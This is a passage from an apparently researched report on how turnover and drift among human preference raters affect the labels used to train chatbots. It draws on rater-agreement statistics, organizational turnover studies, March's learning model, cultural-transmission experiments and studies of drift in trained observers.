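$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the first group, one label was so much more common than the other that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Actual agreement was 73.9%, only a fifth of the way from 67% to perfect agreement, so the chance-corrected score was 0.20.

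The short definition had no measurable effect. Raters who had it apparently relied on their own opinions, since they disagreed about mostly the same posts as the first group. The detailed guidelines produced strong agreement, which is good evidence that not every standard is mostly tacit. But these raters were answering a yes-or-no question about short posts, and raters have far more to weigh when they choose between two long answers that are both true.

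Label drift is a problem mainly in prescriptive tasks, where the lab wants an item to get the same label whenever it is rated. If a lab is surveying opinion and people's opinions change, the labels should change too. Turnover can still bias a survey by changing whose opinions it records. If a lab replaces older raters with students, the labels may shift even though opinions in the population it meant to study have not.

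Preference labeling often mixes prescribed standards with raters' own judgment. OpenAI's instructions were prescriptive about truth and harm but left borderline cases to each rater. Röttger and colleagues use the term "undesirable middle ground" for data that neither captures a range of beliefs nor consistently encodes one. This mixture makes drift hard to identify, because before a lab can call a change in how raters judge tone or length an error, it has to decide whether it ever had a standard for them.

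### Is there a shared standard to lose?

Experienced raters may never have had much of an unwritten standard. If they answer hard cases more or less arbitrarily, replacing them only swaps one set of arbitrary answers for another. Ghafouri and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for this view, arguing that people often give a rating without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

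One analysis used two datasets: PRISM, which contains individual people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains scores for how harmful a prompt is. It used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater's own scores. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

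The PRISM figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears. The method paired ratings of the same prompt even when the answers differed, so a rater who gave 80 to a good answer and 60 to a poor one could count as inconsistent. The paper also reports two very different totals for PRISM, with 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in its main results and 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix. Of the 136 pairs, only 65 involved identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model.

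Those 44 cases are the cleanest. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. But they picked these cases because the scores conflicted, and they did not report how often people gave identical answers similar scores, so we can't use the 44 cases to calculate how often raters are inconsistent.

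PluriHarms tests the effect of wording more fairly, but only on three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Between the two wordings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

None of this tests trained contract raters directly. PRISM and PluriHarms collected people's own scores, so they are closer to descriptive tasks than to contract work with corner cases, calibration and reviewers. Their raters scored each item separately, while a preference label records only which of two answers is better. Someone in a generous mood may add 20 points to both answers and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better.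 They chose these datasets because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in more widely used ones. For the same reason, nobody outside the labs can run the test on contract raters.

Turnover could still change the labels even if the unwritten standard were weak. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the more consistent raters left first for better jobs, the labels could become more permissive without any change in convention.

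OpenAI's raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which gives a rough idea of how much they shared. If chance agreement between two answers is 50%, the formula above gives a kappa of about 0.45, roughly midway between Röttger's raters with a short definition and those with detailed guidelines. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but 0.45 is well above chance. Some of that agreement came from the written instructions and from clear-cut pairs that any careful reader would judge alike, and a newcomer could match it on the first day. The lab could lose the rest when the team leaves. To measure that part, a lab would need to give veterans and newly trained raters the same hard pairs and compare how often each group agrees with the veterans' usual choice. No lab appears to have published that comparison.

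## What does an organization lose when its people leave?

Nobody has published a study of what a labeling team loses when its veterans leave, but researchers have studied turnover in shops, ambulance companies and laboratory groups for decades. On average, workplaces with more turnover perform slightly worse. But results vary widely between workplaces, and in some, moderate turnover goes with better performance. These studies apply only partly to raters because they measured sales, productivity or errors, not whether newcomers made the same judgments as the people they replaced.

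### The average cost is small

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in performance between organizations. A larger review, *Collective turnover* (Hancock and colleagues, 2017), combined 2,149 results from 159 studies and also found a negative relationship overall, with some evidence that the relationship is curved. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) reports that about a fifth of the studies in this literature find a curve, in most cases an inverted U, where performance improves with turnover up to a point and then declines.

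An average near zero can combine harm in some workplaces with benefits in others. In *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* (2013), Hausknecht and Holwerda argue that the turnover rate alone leaves out too much, including how good the leavers were, whether they left all at once, which positions they held, and how good the remaining members and the newcomers are. These factors also matter for raters, since a project loses more when its busiest people leave or when everyone leaves at once.

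Most of the evidence is also correlational, and a badly run store may lose both staff and customers. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2021) avoided this problem with a trial in which the chief executive of a large retail chain asked randomly chosen store managers to do what they could to reduce quitting. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, but sales did not change. These managers spent more time on personnel and less on customer service, which may have canceled out any benefit of keeping staff.

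### Knowledge that leaves with people

An organization can lose experience because people leave or because the skills of those who stay decline. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separated the two using data on ambulance companies and their workers, and found that turnover had twice the effect of declining skills. In a labeling team, the equivalents would be veterans leaving and the remaining raters gradually changing their habits. That ratio is unlikely to hold for raters, who don't practice a physical skill, but a lab could separate the two effects if its labels were dated and each rater kept the same pseudonym.

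In 1995, Linda Argote and colleagues compared laboratory groups that kept their members with groups that took in replacements, and the stable groups performed better. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) found that the effect of turnover depends on who can talk to whom. The researchers asked 109 groups of four to build a small program that sorted and searched news items. In some groups, all four members could message each other. In the others, three members could message only the fourth, who acted as a hub. After 30 minutes of practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups with a newcomer who had received the same training but had never practiced.

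Groups made about two errors on average. Replacing a member raised the estimated number of errors by 0.7 in the fully connected groups and lowered it by 1.6 in the hub groups. The groups also had to think of new features for the program, and came up with 4.4 on average. After a replacement, the fully connected groups came up with 1.3 fewer features and the hub groups with 1.4 more. The 0.7-error increase could easily be chance, so the difference between the two kinds of group is the firmer finding. The researchers argue that members of a fully connected group learn who is good at what and divide the work accordingly, in a way that a newcomer can't see. In a hub group, they say, the newcomer knows at once whom to talk to, and these groups did send their newcomers more messages.

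Raters usually judge alone, so they need a division of labor less, but they do need to know whom to ask about a hard case. A project where one lead answers every question resembles the hub groups, and newcomers might settle in faster there than on a project where raters work out hard cases among themselves. The project's unwritten standards would then depend heavily on the lead.

Argote and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which groups with one new member did worse than both stable groups and completely new ones. The remaining members tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions and expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role. Replacing a whole team might therefore be better for output than replacing one person, but it could be worse for preserving a labeling standard. A completely new team has no memory of the old conventions, while a newcomer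 whom the veterans ignore can't change them.

### Why written procedures help

Stores that follow set procedures seem to lose less when staff leave. Ton and Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), analyzed 48 months of turnover data from the stores of a large US retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from prescribed procedures, but not measurable in stores whose managers insisted on them. The managers who enforced procedures may also have been better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. But in a 2006 laboratory experiment by Rao and Argote, turnover also hurt groups less when they had a structure of roles and procedures.

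Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019), in *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, followed 30 divisions of a single agency and compared tasks with more and fewer prescribed rules. For the highly prescribed tasks, they found an inverted U between turnover and performance. This fits only loosely with the retail result, which was a flat relationship. The measures also differed, since Wynen and colleagues looked at how far rules for a task existed, while Ton and Huckman looked at how strictly managers applied them.

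Both enforcement and the kind of task matter in a labeling project. Two vendors can have identical guidelines, but one may check its raters' work against them every week while the other only counts finished tasks. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Marking down an answer that wrongly approves the cover letter is that kind of work, because the guidelines settle the case and a newcomer can look it up. The guidelines don't settle the choice between the blunt and the soft answer. If the retail result carries over, turnover should have little effect on the first kind of label, at least where someone enforces the guidelines. It could still change the second kind a great deal, because managers have no written rule to enforce.

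Organizational structure can also limit the damage. Carley, in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992), simulated organizations that solved a stream of similar problems, each too complex for one person to understand fully. Members made decisions based on their own past experience. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less than teams, particularly when the problem could not be split into separate parts. The organization's knowledge was stored in its members' memories and in the structure of who advised whom. Preference rating differs from Carley's task because each rater sees the whole comparison. Still, a project with reviewers above the raters is a small hierarchy, and it may keep more of its standard when many raters leave in a month than one where all the raters are equals.

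### When some turnover pays

The clearest field evidence that turnover can help comes from *Searching for the Optimal Level of Employee Turnover* (Siebert and Zubanov, 2009), which tracked 325 stores of a British clothing retailer from 1995 to 1999. Among part-time sales assistants, productivity rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. Among the smaller group of full-timers, whom the company managed for long-term commitment, higher turnover went with lower productivity throughout the range. In a working-paper version, Siebert and Zubanov put the best rate at about 20% a year, with productivity 2.5% higher than at zero turnover.

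Contract raters look more like the part-timers, since many work short hours for low pay and few vendors seem to plan for long careers. Their annual turnover is probably well above 20%, but that figure comes from clothing sales in the 1990s and is a poor guide to the best turnover rate for people who judge chatbot answers.

Turnover might raise productivity because of who leaves. Zubanov and Shakina start from the idea that some people are poor matches for their jobs and that poor matches are likelier to quit. Suppose half the staff are poor matches, 20% of the staff leave, and 70% of the leavers are poor matches. If half of the newcomers are poor matches too, the share of poor matches falls to

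$$50\% - 20\% \times 70\% + 20\% \times 50\% = 46\%$$

If half of an organization's workers are poor matches and everybody leaves, half of the newcomers will be poor matches too, and nothing has improved. The benefit per departure therefore shrinks as turnover rises, while each departure still disrupts the work. If the best people leave first, turnover may bring no benefit. In the two retail firms that Zubanov and Shakina studied, the net cost of turnover was about zero in one and 1% of sales in the other. The second firm relied more on its workers' knowledge, paid more competitively, and selected and trained its staff more thoroughly.

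For a lab, a poor match might be a careless rater, whose departure would make the labels less noisy, or a careful rater who reads the guidelines differently from the reviewers. If raters who prefer soft answers quit because reviewers keep returning their work, agreement within batches will probably rise. The share of labels favoring blunt answers will also rise, even though nobody has changed their mind or the guidelines.

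### March's simulation

The organization theorist James March argued that turnover can also help because of who arrives, even if the newcomers know less than the people they replace. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people and a "code", meaning the norms, rules and procedures that the organization passes on to its members. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 questions, each with a right answer of 1 or −1. Each member starts with random answers to some questions and no opinion on the others. The code starts with no answers.

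Each period goes as follows:

1. Wherever the code has an answer and a member disagrees with it, the member adopts the code's answer with probability $p_1$.
2. The simulation identifies the members who are right on more questions than the code. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, the code switches to their answer with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. With $p_2 = 0.5$ and a margin of three people, the chance is 87.5%.
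3. In the runs with turnover, each member leaves with probability $p_3$, and someone with random beliefs takes their place.

Members never observe reality. They learn only from the code, and the code improves only by copying members whose beliefs are more accurate. If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with the same beliefs as the code, including its mistakes, so there is no one more accurate to copy and the code stops improving. This happens sooner when members learn quickly, and the final beliefs are then less accurate on average.

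Newcomers allow the code to improve again. They know less on average than the people they replace, so turnover lowers the members' average knowledge, but they have not yet absorbed the code's mistakes. Once the code has an answer to every question, a newcomer with random beliefs disagrees with it on about 20 of the 30. If $p_1$ is 0.9, the newcomer adopts most of the code's answers in the first period and still disagrees on about two. If the newcomer happens to be right about those two, they now have more correct answers than the code, and their answers can correct it. March found that moderate turnover improved the code when members learned quickly. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code worse because people left before they had absorbed many of its correct answers.

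A simplified version makes it possible to calculate the effect exactly. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduces reality to a single question. Suppose the code is wrong, one member is right, and nobody leaves. In each period the code adopts the member's answer with probability $q$. If it doesn't, the member may give in and adopt the code's wrong answer, with probability $p$. The organization ends up right if the code moves first, and the chance of that is

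$$\frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 91% for a member who conforms slowly ($p = 0.1$) but only 53% for one who conforms quickly ($p = 0.9$). Now let the member leave with probability $u$ in each period, and let the replacement guess the answer at random. Sooner or later somebody guesses right, and the code copies them and stays right for good. The only remaining errors are those of newcomers who haven't yet learned from the code. In an organization with one member, the long-run chance that this member is right becomes

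$$\frac{p + (\tfrac{1}{2} - p)u}{p + (1-p)u}$$

The table gives the results of both formulas for $q = 0.5$.

| How readily the member conforms ($p$) | No turnover | 1% per period | 10% per period | 50% per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 95% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

In the long run, a little turnover helps in every row, and the organization can tolerate much more of it when the member conforms readily. Over only two periods, Jo finds that zero turnover is best if the code learns quickly from the member who is right.

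Turnover matters more if the right answers change. In one of March's experiments, each answer had a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code became more accurate at first and then fell back to the level of guessing, because a group that agrees on everything has nobody to learn the new answers from. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. In Jo's one-question version, with $p$ and $q$ both at 0.5, the best turnover rate is about 11% per period if reality has a 1% chance of being redrawn at random, and about 26% if the chance is 10%.

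Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the full model and found that the best turnover rate was around 1% per period when reality was fixed. Turnover at the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% when reality was fixed and 42% when it changed. We can't compare these rates with the annual turnover of raters because a simulated period has no length in weeks or months. Rodan also found that members could supply the variety themselves by occasionally trying out beliefs at random, so an organization in this model can keep learning without losing anyone.

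### What plays the part of reality for preference labels?

March's newcomers improve the code only because the simulation has fixed right answers and the code copies the people who have more of them. Some preference labels can be checked in a similar way, such as whether the cover letter names the wrong company. If the veterans have stopped checking names and a newcomer catches the mistake, a reviewer can confirm that the newcomer is right. March's argument applies fairly well to labels like this.

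When raters disagree about whether 250 words is too long, it is much harder to say who is right. The lab could treat its own wishes as the right answer and have reviewers return labels that depart from them. But the lab may never have decided how blunt its model should be, and a reviewer who applies the raters' existing convention can't correct that convention.

Users are a better candidate, because their reactions don't depend on what the raters believe. But Meta saw engagement fall for its emoji-heavy chat model only after training and releasing that version. The drop applied to the model as a whole, so Meta could not tell from it which raters had been right about which pairs. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of answer quality.

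A lab that mainly wants consistency could treat its old labels as reality, so that the right choice on the cover letter pair is whatever the March cohort chose. Under that definition, veterans usually know more than newcomers and have less to learn from them. Newcomers could still help if the whole team had drifted together, because a newcomer trained on the original labels might be closer to the old standard than the veterans who once applied it.

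Without such a check, a team needs another way to decide whose judgment the convention follows. Rodan tested seniority by letting the code learn from the longest-serving members instead of the most accurate ones. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing. There is no obvious reason why deferring to the most forceful rater, as in the GlobalLogic consensus meetings, would work any better. A team that settles hard cases this way loses experience when raters leave but has no reliable way to benefit from what newcomers bring. The newcomers' different tastes may push the convention in any direction, or the veterans may train those tastes out of them. (Separate experiments address whether a convention can outlive everyone who started it.)

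The field studies' measures would miss most of this. If new raters work as fast as the old ones but apply a different convention, a retail study's measures would show no harm from turnover. Even the finding that strict procedures protect performance doesn't show that they protect a convention, because a store can keep its profit margin while its staff change everything the procedures leave open.

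A changed standard can also be better. If users have come to prefer shorter answers since the veterans were trained, a stable team may keep rewarding long ones, much as March's code kept its old answers after reality had changed. Newcomers who use chatbots every day might notice the change first. To benefit, the lab would have to compare the newcomers' choices with what current users prefer, then decide whether to write the change into the guidelines. If it skips that step and trains on old and new labels together, the reward model learns from both standards.

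## Do unwritten conventions survive when members are replaced one by one?

Laboratory groups can keep a convention after everyone who started it has left, but how long it lasts varies widely. Some conventions lasted through every replacement the researchers made, while others faded after a few, usually because newcomers' own judgment favored a different answer and the task gave them no reason to follow the group instead.

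In most of these experiments, a small group works on a task, one member leaves, and someone who has never seen the task takes the empty place. Each replacement counts as a generation. If a group of four always loses its longest-serving member, all the founders are gone after four replacements, and later newcomers can learn the group's habits only from people who also joined as replacements.

### A planted illusion

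In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell planted a false judgment in small groups to see how long it would last. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimeters. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had shown in the 1930s that most people exaggerate the movement if they first hear exaggerated estimates from confederates, who secretly work for the experimenter. Jacobs and Campbell's groups were mostly confederates at first. New people gradually replaced the confederates, and then the earlier participants.

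The exaggeration was still detectable about four or five generations after the last confederate had left, according to Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. Estimates then tended to return to the level of groups that had never included a confederate. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*).

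If most untrained people preferred the soft answer to the cover letter, a team's preference for the blunt one would resemble the exaggerated estimates. A newcomer who sees the veterans' choices moves toward them, but perhaps not all the way, so the next newcomer learns a slightly weaker form of the preference.

Weick and Gilfillan followed up in 1971 by planting task-solving strategies in groups. Caldwell and Eve report that the groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully over multiple generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated alternative. Among raters, a complicated habit such as checking every reference before giving an answer credit for it would be at similar risk, especially if the time limit per task is short.

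### Conventions that pay

In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) let conventions arise by themselves. Groups of four students chose together between anagrams on red and blue cards. A red anagram earned each member 10 cents, while a blue one earned 25 cents but then made the group wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations. The researchers ran six sessions with each waiting time.

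An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 12.5 cents a minute with the one-minute wait, 8.3 with the two-minute wait and 6.3 with the three-minute wait. All six groups with the three-minute wait strongly preferred red by the fourth generation and kept that preference, apart from two temporary shifts. Most groups with the two-minute wait came to prefer red, but two of them later shifted toward blue. With the one-minute wait, blue was slightly better, but earnings varied too much for groups to see this reliably, and their preferences kept fluctuating.

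Replacing members can even improve a practice when people can see what works. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) had ten chains of ten people build paper planes, with each person watching earlier builders for five minutes before starting. The average best throw rose from 2.3 meters for the first builders to 7.1 meters for the tenth.

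Payoffs do not always correct a bad convention, though. In two of Baum and colleagues' pilot runs with a two-minute wait, groups settled on blue and went straight back to it after the experimenter made them try red. Few participants timed the waits or worked out how much they lost by waiting. In other groups, someone began writing out combinations of letters to solve hard anagrams, and the rest copied this for several generations. The method rarely helped, and every group eventually gave it up.

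An arbitrary convention can also be useful simply because other people use it. In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Smith (2012) had groups of four play a drawing game in which one member used a black pen to convey a color and the other three guessed it. After each round, the drawer left, the most experienced guesser became the drawer, and a newcomer joined. Sixteen chains of ten people completed seven rounds, and the fastest chain won a prize.

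In one chain, the first drawer conveyed purple with a sketch of Tinky Winky, a purple character from children's television. By the third round the sketch no longer looked like Tinky Winky, but it looked enough like the earlier sketches for the group to recognize it. In the last round, the guessers wrote down their answers privately. The most experienced guesser in each chain had joined after all four founders had left. These guessers identified all three of their own group's drawings in 13 of the 16 chains and missed only one in each of the other three. Newcomers got about half right. On drawings from another chain, the experienced guessers had no reliable advantage over newcomers.

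The newcomers copied their predecessors' drawings because the others would understand them, not because anyone had told them to. A rater convention could persist in the same way if a project scores raters on how often they match their colleagues, because following a rule like "take the shorter one" would then raise a rater's score, whatever users prefer. The guessers also had trouble with drawings from other chains, which suggests that a rater with years of experience at another vendor may know little about a new project's conventions.

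### When raters can't see what pays

Raters seldom find out whether a label was right, and Caldwell and Eve tested the effect of similar uncertainty. In 20 chains of five people, each person studied photographs of two earlier towers, then had seven minutes to build a tower from spaghetti and modeling clay. The participants never worked face to face. The first photographs in each chain showed towers the experimenter had built to one of two designs.

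Everyone earned more for a taller tower. In half the chains, the researchers also said they would test each tower's stability before measuring it. They never ran the tests, but the warning made it harder to predict whether a new design would pay. The researchers excluded from their analysis two of these chains, where the setting had probably made the warning less believable.

The third, fourth and fifth builders in each chain had never seen the experimenter's towers. In the chains with the warning, their towers still scored about 2.2 out of 4 for features of the planted design. In the other chains, their towers scored about 1.3, which was no better than chance. Participants copied the worse of the two designs just as well as the better one, although in the chains that began with the worse design, the towers that most resembled it tended to be the shortest.

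This seems to contradict the anagram experiment, in which conventions were strongest where payoffs were clearest. The results probably differ because the anagram groups had to discover the better choice before they could pass it on. The tower builders started with a design whose height they could see in the photograph, so copying it was safer than trying a new one that might collapse.

Raters who join an established project are more like the tower builders, because a convention already exists and a reviewer may return their work if they depart from it. That should slow the convention's decline. But even with the warning, the resemblance to the planted towers weakened along the chains, and Caldwell and Eve expected it to fall to chance within another few generations.

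### Conventions presented as rules

In 1977, Zucker repeated the experiment with the point of light but gave participants instructions that emphasized their membership of an organization. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the exaggerated estimates then passed to newcomers more faithfully. In a later review, Zucker (1987) describes an institutional pattern of behavior as having the quality of a rule and belonging to a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. "Take the shorter one" has little of this rule-like quality when a colleague offers it as a tip, but more when the person running the training presents it as how the project works.

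Explanations also seem to help conventions last. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs played a game that paid them only if both players chose the same option, though each player earned more from a different one. When pairs received advice from their predecessors, choices stayed stable for long periods, with brief bursts of change. Choices kept fluctuating when pairs saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs.

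The anagram groups began instructing newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. Accurate explanations were about eight times as common as false ones, and orders without an explanation, such as "Just choose red", were even rarer than false explanations. About 10% of what veterans told newcomers was false in groups with the two longer waits, compared with 4% in groups with the shortest. For example, some veterans exaggerated the length of the wait, which may have persuaded newcomers to go along sooner. A team of raters might likewise keep a convention but forget the real reason for it, and then apply it to cases it was never meant for.

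### A simple model of persistence

Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the distance between the team's convention and the judgment of untrained people. If the distance starts at $d_0$, then after $k$ generations it is

$$d_k = r^k d_0$$

With $r = 0.8$, 51% of the distance is left after three generations and 11% after ten. The table applies this to the cover letter, assuming untrained people choose the blunt answer 30% of the time and the original team chose it 70% of the time.

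| Fraction kept ($r$) | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 50% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 64% | 61% | 54% |

The value of $r$ depends on how many veterans remain and how much newcomers learn from them. Suppose newcomers make a share $f$ of the labels and move a fraction $w$ of the way from their own taste to the team's current standard. If the veterans don't change, and the people who left were typical of the team, then

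$$r = 1 - f(1 - w)$$

If one person in a group of four is a newcomer who moves 20% of the way toward the group's convention, $r = 0.8$. If the newcomer moves 80% of the way, $r = 0.95$. If a lab replaces the whole team with people who never meet the old one and learn nothing of its habits, $f$ is 1, $w$ is 0, and the convention disappears in one step.

A pool that loses half its members a year takes about five months to replace a quarter of them. If 80% of the distance remained each time a quarter was replaced, half the distance would be gone in about 15 months. But nobody has measured $r$ for contract raters, so this is only an illustration.

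Reviewers can stop the decline before it is complete. Suppose that after each replacement they close a fifth of the gap between the team's current standard and the original one. With $r = 0.8$, the distance from untrained judgment then levels off at

$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 56\%$$

of its starting value, and the team continues to choose the blunt answer about 52% of the time. This works only as long as the reviewers themselves keep the original standard, and they leave too.

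### Which way conventions should drift

Experiments with chains of learners support the model's assumption that a fading convention moves toward what untrained people would have chosen anyway. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English participants retell Native American folk tales, each working from the previous person's version. They dropped supernatural elements that made no sense to them or put familiar events in their place. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025) describes later experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the person before. Whatever relationship a chain began with, it moved toward forms that people seem to find natural, such as a straight line sloping upward.

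*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (2020) credits Griffiths with the first formal proof that such chains converge on the learners' prior, meaning what they expected before learning anything. The proof applies to learning without other pressures. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013) likewise treats the end point of a chain as the state a culture reaches without anything resembling natural selection. A reviewer who accepts some labels and rejects others applies that kind of pressure.

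For raters, this suggests the hypothesis that conventions contrary to lay taste should fade first, with judgments shifting toward that taste. Suppose a team has learned to favor short answers and ignore unchecked references. If newcomers are impressed by long answers full of references, much as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* tended to be impressed by dense answers, both conventions should weaken as veterans leave. A convention of favoring polite wording might survive even if the entire team is replaced, because most newcomers would favor it without training. Where newcomers have no preference, a convention could still change, but the hypothesis doesn't predict in which direction. No study appears to have tested any of this on contract raters, though measurements of drift among exam markers and trained observers are relevant.

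Lay taste also depends on whom a project hires, so a switch from teachers to software engineers could change the direction of the drift. The drift may also end at a more extreme preference than any individual newcomer holds. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* (2016) explains that repeated transmission can turn a weak bias in learners into a nearly universal feature of a language. A team whose newcomers lean only slightly toward longer answers might, after several rounds of turnover, favor them almost every time.

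### How rating work differs from the experiments

The anagram groups had to reach a consensus before each choice, so veterans lost money until the newcomer agreed. Baum and colleagues suggest that experienced members might be less inclined to teach if people could choose and solve their own anagrams. Raters mostly judge alone, and many may never meet a colleague. The tower builders never worked face to face either, but they could study photographs of their predecessors' work, while a rater on a large platform may never see anyone else's labels.

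On the other hand, written guidelines stay in place when people leave, so lay taste is less likely to take over in the cases they settle. New raters may also work alongside veterans for months, whereas a generation in the anagram experiment lasted 12 minutes. The anagram and drawing experiments always removed the longest-serving member, while many rating pools probably have a long-serving core. A convention held by that core could last much longer than it would in a laboratory group, unless a canceled contract removes everyone at once.

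If pay or continued work depends on agreement with other raters, the decline may not be gradual. As long as most of the team picks the blunt answer, a newcomer who prefers the soft one may lose pay or work by choosing it. Because the incentive rewards agreement with the current team, it pushes the remaining veterans to switch once enough newcomers have joined for the soft answer to win most comparisons. The labels might barely change for a year, then reverse within a few weeks.

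## How far do rating standards move, with and without turnover?

A rating standard can move even if nobody leaves the team. OpenAI looked for this among its raters in 2020 and found no movement it could distinguish from noise. Studies of other trained judges have found larger changes, some within a single day. The largest came when judges believed nobody was comparing their work with a fixed reference.

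### OpenAI's check in 2020

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, using raters who chose the better of two short summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses the term "labeler drift" for a gradual shift in the criteria that raters apply, which could happen as new raters are hired or existing ones gain experience. The researchers worried that raters would agree with them less or change which models' summaries they preferred.

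The raters' standards had plenty of room to drift because their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance but gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another. The instructions described making these trade-offs as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

To watch for drift, the researchers had raters in most batches compare a summary from the supervised baseline with the reference summary that the post's author had written. The baseline was a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A change in how often raters chose its summaries would probably mean that their preferences had changed. The researchers found that the rate "stayed relatively constant, within noise".

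This is direct evidence that a lab's raters can keep to the same standard throughout a project, but the test was not sensitive. Stiennon and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without figures, and noise can hide a fairly large shift when comparisons are few. Their reward model data include 12,779 comparisons between reference summaries and the second version of the baseline, but only 438 between reference summaries and one model from the third version, which gives a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way.

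The baseline also changed, from 750 million parameters in the first version to 1.3 or 6.7 billion in later ones, so the later versions probably wrote better summaries and should have won more often. If the researchers switched to the newest version each time, a constant rate could mean that raters became harder on the baseline as it improved.

OpenAI's researchers also supervised these raters closely, answering their questions, giving them regular feedback and repeatedly measuring how often the raters agreed with them. On one sample, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A vendor that trains thousands of people in less than a week can't offer the same attention. The check is also six years old and covers summaries of a few dozen words, which leave less room for disagreement about length and tone than today's answers do.

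### What trained observers did after training

Psychologists had faced the same problem decades earlier. Their studies of children's behavior relied on observers who watched a family or a classroom and sorted what they saw into categories. Researchers trained the observers until they agreed with a reference coding, then assumed they would stay accurate.

In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) tested that assumption on 18 students. Each student watched a videotape of three mothers and their four children, five minutes a day for 12 days, and coded it using 19 categories for a person's behavior and seven for other people's reactions. Two experimenters had already agreed on a reference coding of the whole tape. Each student trained until they had matched at least 70% of the reference on two consecutive days, which took four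 or five sessions. The experimenters then told the students that they would be coding new material and that nobody else would code it.

Agreement with the reference fell immediately, by 16% on average, and then stayed roughly level. No one had joined or left. Taplin and Reid also cite two earlier experiments with larger drops. In Reid's 1970 study, which used a more complicated code, agreement fell by 25 percentage points on the first day after training. In a 1971 study by Romanczyk and colleagues, it fell even further, although the observers used a code of only nine categories and had at least three months of training and experience.

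Not all of this was a change of standard. Six of the students knew that two of their later sessions would count as checks. Their agreement rose on those days and fell again afterward, so they could still apply the reference standard and were probably less careful the rest of the time. Another six expected the experimenters to check a random 20% of their work later. This made no significant difference, but a group of six is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Harder material may also explain some of the fall, because agreement tended to be lower on segments in which people did more kinds of things.

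A lab would see much the same thing if its raters could recognize test items and rated them more carefully. Their scores on those items would overstate the quality of their everyday labels.

Carelessness can also look like drift. Suppose a team chooses the blunt answer to the cover letter 70% of the time, then starts clicking at random on one pair in six. Random clicks favor each answer half the time, so the overall rate becomes

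$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 70\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 50\% \approx 66.7\%$$

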